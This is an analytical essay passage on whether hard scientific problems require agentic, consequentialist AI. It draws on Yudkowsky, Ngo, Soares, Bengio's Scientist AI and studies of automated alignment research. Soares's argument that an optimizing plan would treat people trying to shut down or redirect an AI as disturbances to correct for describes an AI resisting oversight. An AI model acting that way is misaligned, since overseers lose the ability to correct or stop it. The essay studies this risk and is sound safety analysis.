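Ngo asked where the search takes place in an animal, and suggested that the visual cortex, which recognises objects, only matches patterns. Yudkowsky agreed that it plausibly runs no search, or only small local ones, but added that no animal is only a visual cortex. A cat as a whole finds movements that catch the mouse, wherever the mouse starts. It can do so without imagining plans, because each failed hunt slightly adjusts many parts of its brain in ways shaped by evolution. In this comparison, AlphaFold 2 corresponds to the visual cortex, and the biologists and engineers around it to the rest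 of the cat.

Yudkowsky also argued that the danger comes from the work, not from the kind of machine that does it. He imagined a time machine with no mind that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. Some outputs that lead to more paperclips also kill people, whether or not a mind finds them.

Soares, who moderated, explained the argument further in his notes. A plan that works in many different circumstances must include ways to get back on course when something goes wrong. Its steps must also fit together, unlike a plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then those apples for four oranges. Soares compared a good plan to a laser, whose light waves move in step. People who try to shut down or redirect an AI are one more disturbance, so a plan that corrects for disturbances will tend to correct for them too, unless the AI's designers find a way to make an exception.

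Neither man presented this as a logical necessity. When Ngo paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that an AI "will need" a general search to solve difficult tasks, Yudkowsky answered, "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He was predicting what developers would build first. He said that an AI trained to drive red cars will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones, although somebody could in principle build one that can't.

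### How they ranked kinds of science

Yudkowsky worried least about an AI that proves theorems, since a machine can check the proofs and the AI doesn't need to model the real world. He worried more about an AI that explains data other people collected, such as readings from a particle collider. Active science worried him more still, because designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses, which is planning. He warned that training an AI to explain collider data might produce an active scientist by accident, if that happened to be a simple way to do the job.

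AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, like the AI with the collider data, depend on measurements that other people collected. Yudkowsky thought this dependence would make such systems less dangerous, but he doubted that they could do enough. He thought the first developers of very powerful AI would have to carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he knew of none that required only the analysis of existing data.

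His standard example of the power required was designing self-replicating microscopic machines. He told Ngo that if this posed no new kind of problem beyond protein folding, people could perhaps do it safely with a then-hypothetical AlphaFold 3, which would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe this, but he thought one of the more plausible miracles was that a network might learn to design such machines from a huge number of shallow patterns, without learning enough to understand the people around it.

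Ngo replied that natural selection shaped human brains to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science, so an AI trained on science could be far better than people at research and much worse at seeking power. He added that people could fill the gaps in what a less general AI can do. Later that month he circulated a written case, which was published with Yudkowsky's comments in the same series by the two of them. In it he pointed out that systems far less general than researchers had expected had mastered chess, Go and protein folding. He predicted that this pattern would continue until AI was superhuman at many types of scientific research.

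Yudkowsky said he could easily accept an AI proving a theorem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but that designing machinery to be built by proteins was a different order of problem. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 therefore does little to decide between his view and Ngo's. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also says that AlphaFold 2 silenced people who doubted whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. That point is about what a very capable AI could do, and it is compatible with Ngo's.

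### "Any system that solves a hard problem must reason about consequences"

This is the strongest form of the view, and a single exception refutes it. One swimmer disproves the claim that nobody can cross the English Channel without a boat, however many years of coaching she had. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 solved a hard problem without choosing its output for any effect on the world, and the cost of its training data doesn't change that.

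AlphaFold 2 may well do something like a search, since it refines a structure over many steps, and a defender could point to this. But it searches for the shape that best fits the sequence, not for an output that will cause some outcome. Yudkowsky made the same distinction when he said that the visual cortex has "the epistemic nature rather than the planning nature".

A defender could also say that protein folding stopped being a hard problem once the PDB was large enough. This is partly true, because finding a protein's shape is easier with 130,000 solved examples than with none. But if a problem counts as hard only when no predictor can solve it, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer predicts anything. The neural-network wave functions are also a problem for this defence, because they needed no archive of solved examples.

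So the counterexample still refutes the universal claim, despite its dependence on data. But the refutation matters less than it seems, because Yudkowsky had already disavowed that claim.

### "Somebody must reason about consequences along the way"

A weaker claim is that consequentialist cognition must occur somewhere in the process, if not in the AI. The counterexample does not refute this claim, because people did plenty of such reasoning when they chose the experiments, scores and network designs.

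But the claim is true of almost anything people make on purpose, including a dictionary. It is relevant to AI safety only if we also assume that an AI will have to take over the reasoning. Nothing in the history of AlphaFold 2 supports that assumption, since people did the reasoning and still can.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could become highly capable in every area as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and delivers a result. In a laboratory organized this way, one service might predict structures, another might suggest measurements and another might schedule the instruments, while people decide what the laboratory is for. Drexler allowed for agents among the services, but none would need long-range goals of its own.

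Soares objected to arrangements like this in his notes, writing that a loop in which an AI and people replan together is still a plan, and that if it works, it will correct course in the same way. Yudkowsky similarly saw no obvious gain in safety from having people read a superintelligence's DNA sequences and retype them into an email instead of letting the AI send them.

That is persuasive when people carry out a plan they don't understand, but much less so when they ask for a fact. A biologist who asks AlphaFold 2 for a structure can compare it with a measurement, and she decides what to do with it. If she instead receives 500 laboratory steps that nobody can understand, she has handed over the reasoning, even if she carries out every step herself. The safety of keeping people in the loop depends on how much of R and how much of the argmax they leave to the AI.

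### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" meant to design experiments while leaving the choice to people. It has two parts. One generates theories that would explain the available data, and the other answers questions by working out how probable each answer is under those theories. Both track their own uncertainty.

A Scientist AI's probabilities can help a biologist choose experiments. In the earlier example of two genes, the AI would give the probability, under each theory, that Y becomes active if the biologist forces X on. A short calculation uses such probabilities to rank possible experiments by expected information gain, and the biologist decides which to run.

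Bengio adds several safeguards against hidden goals. Developers would fix the training objective in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the effects of the Scientist AI's answers. They could also ask the Scientist AI to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't gain accuracy by making its forecasts come true. Bengio argues that the objective has a single best solution, which the system should approach more closely with more computing power.

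The proposed system still needs data. Bengio accepts that more informative data would reduce the system's uncertainty and reveal aspects of the world that would otherwise stay hidden. He also accepts that a user could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happens after each action. Yudkowsky made much the same point about a planner that only considers hypothetical situations, which becomes dangerous when somebody gives it a real situation.

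One reader of Bengio's summary objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A network that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, but if its top-rated move is automatically played, the same network is playing chess. The reader also doubted that the best solution is unique, because several models of the world might fit the same data and give different answers to questions nobody can check. In reply, another reader suggested treating the distinction as a matter of degree. On this view, a system is more likely to become a dangerous agent if developers train it on outcomes in the world, over long periods and with rapid feedback, and less likely if they score its answers directly.

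Thinking in degrees also makes sense of the disagreement over whether experiment design is consequentialist. It is by Yudkowsky's definition, because it ranks actions by their results. Ngo answered that a system can do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because a consequentialist also uses that reasoning to choose actions that achieve its goals. Ngo's distinction seems right for a program that ranks a list of experiments written by a biologist, but it becomes harder to maintain if the AI invents the experiments itself and plans a series of them over several years.

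### "Agents will be faster, so people will use them"

Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a company that lets its AI act will beat one that doesn't, because a tool that waits for a person to act on its advice is slow. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to spend time on.

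The argument is strongest in research that takes place entirely on computers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work on training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. Their score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (method − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

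If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The agents achieved this PGR, well above what human researchers had achieved. According to Anthropic, nine agents working in parallel spent a total of 800 hours on the work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

At those prices many laboratories will choose agents. The incentive is weaker in biology, where results may take weeks and most of the benefit comes from the first two or three rounds of adaptation. Branwen is also right that choosing data can help enormously, but it helps very little unless each test halves the possibilities.

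*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, describes a more worrying version of this incentive. It argues that current AIs are safe because they can't plot and plan, but that they can't make great discoveries for the same reason, so companies that want the discoveries will remove the limit and the safety with it. The essay also predicted that language models would not make stellar discoveries on their own, however large they became. That prediction no longer holds after the mathematical results of 2026, but companies got those results largely by running the models as agents, as the essay would lead one to expect. Competition over agents was also part of the reason DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team.

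A reader replied to the essay that AIs could transform research without being smarter than people. If they were as capable as people and ran 100 times as fast, they could do more alignment research in a year than people have done so far.

The claim about speed may well be true, but it depends on incentives, which laws, insurance costs or a bad accident can change, rather than on a fixed fact about what intelligence requires. It is also close to Yudkowsky's stated worry, which was about what happens first rather than "what can be done in principle". AlphaFold 2 offers little evidence either way, because it was built before there were agents that could do research.

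### What the choice of problems hides

People on both sides tend to read too much into a list of successes. Suppose science has 1,000 important open problems, and 50 of them are suitable for AI because they have plenty of data and a clear score. A laboratory attempts 20 of the 50 and solves 15. Its 75% success rate is good evidence about the other 30 suitable problems but gives no information about the remaining 950. The laboratory could have had the same record if 500 problems had been suitable. The successes of AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast therefore cannot settle whether the number of suitable problems is Listgarten's "very few" or Hassabis's "a lot".

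The same selection also weakens the objection. If nobody has seriously tried a predictor on the 950 problems, the lack of predictor successes there is no evidence that those problems need an agent. Attempts made without all the conditions are more informative, and predictors of RNA structure and of cell responses did badly in them. But no agent has succeeded on those problems either.

Agents, too, have mostly done well on selected problems. According to Baig, Joren and Benton, efforts to automate research have concentrated on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Zhong, Li and colleagues likewise rejected nearly all the scientific benchmarks they considered for testing agents, though some of them for practical reasons. Still, a clear score seems to matter as much to agents as to predictors, so the need for one is not an argument in favor of agents.

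### Judging alignment research

Soares first raised the objection about alignment, which is a good test of whether the tasks that matter most for AI safety resemble protein structure prediction. Alignment lacks solved examples, and its researchers often disagree about what would count as progress.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured one part of the work, telling good research proposals from bad ones. They used a Claude model to write 135 AI safety proposals from the questions behind real proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

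The contrast with protein structure is sharpest in the first round of scores. Two laboratories that measure the same protein usually get nearly the same shape. Before any discussion, two safety researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident in after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human accuracy of 77%.

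The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance. No other model clearly beat chance. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning, so longer reasoning helped.

Some of the errors look fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Neither the researchers nor the model may have given a considered opinion.

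Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what ten researchers prefer, because nobody has carried out the 135 projects to find out which were worth doing. An agent could run some of them, which would give it a real advantage over a predictor. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Experiments can settle some of the factual questions, but not those about systems that don't exist yet, and they can't settle how to weigh importance against novelty. Where experiments can't settle the question, the lack of ground truth is as much a problem for an agent as for AlphaFold 2's successors.

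### Splitting the work into parts with checkable answers

But alignment research need not be a single problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks already measure many failures, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to requests designed to get around a model's rules. They let AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten such failures in small models.

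Anthropic reports that the agents succeeded on all ten without making the models less capable. On deception, their best method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers' ideas closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents' method would raise its score to 94 and the humans' ideas would raise it to 68. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

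This is good evidence that parts of alignment research have checkable answers. The researchers were agents, so it is not evidence that a predictor could have done the same work. But once a part has examples and a score, people can also train a predictor for it, such as a network that estimates whether an answer is deceptive.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that the checkable parts of alignment research can help with the rest. Automated researchers could test methods for supervising AI, examining its internals and detecting when it schemes. For example, they could plant a flaw in a model and see which method finds it, with the planted flaw serving as ground truth. People could then use the methods that work to evaluate research that has no benchmark.

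The argument is weakest where it moves from the parts to the whole. A model can pass every benchmark and still fail in a way nobody thought to measure, and a method that finds planted flaws may miss those that arise naturally. Somebody has to judge whether the tested parts cover the danger, and that judgement is much more like the comparisons in TASTE than like protein folding. In 2021 Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky considered science thornier than theorem-proving partly because people have to understand and judge the answers themselves, and Yudkowsky agreed.
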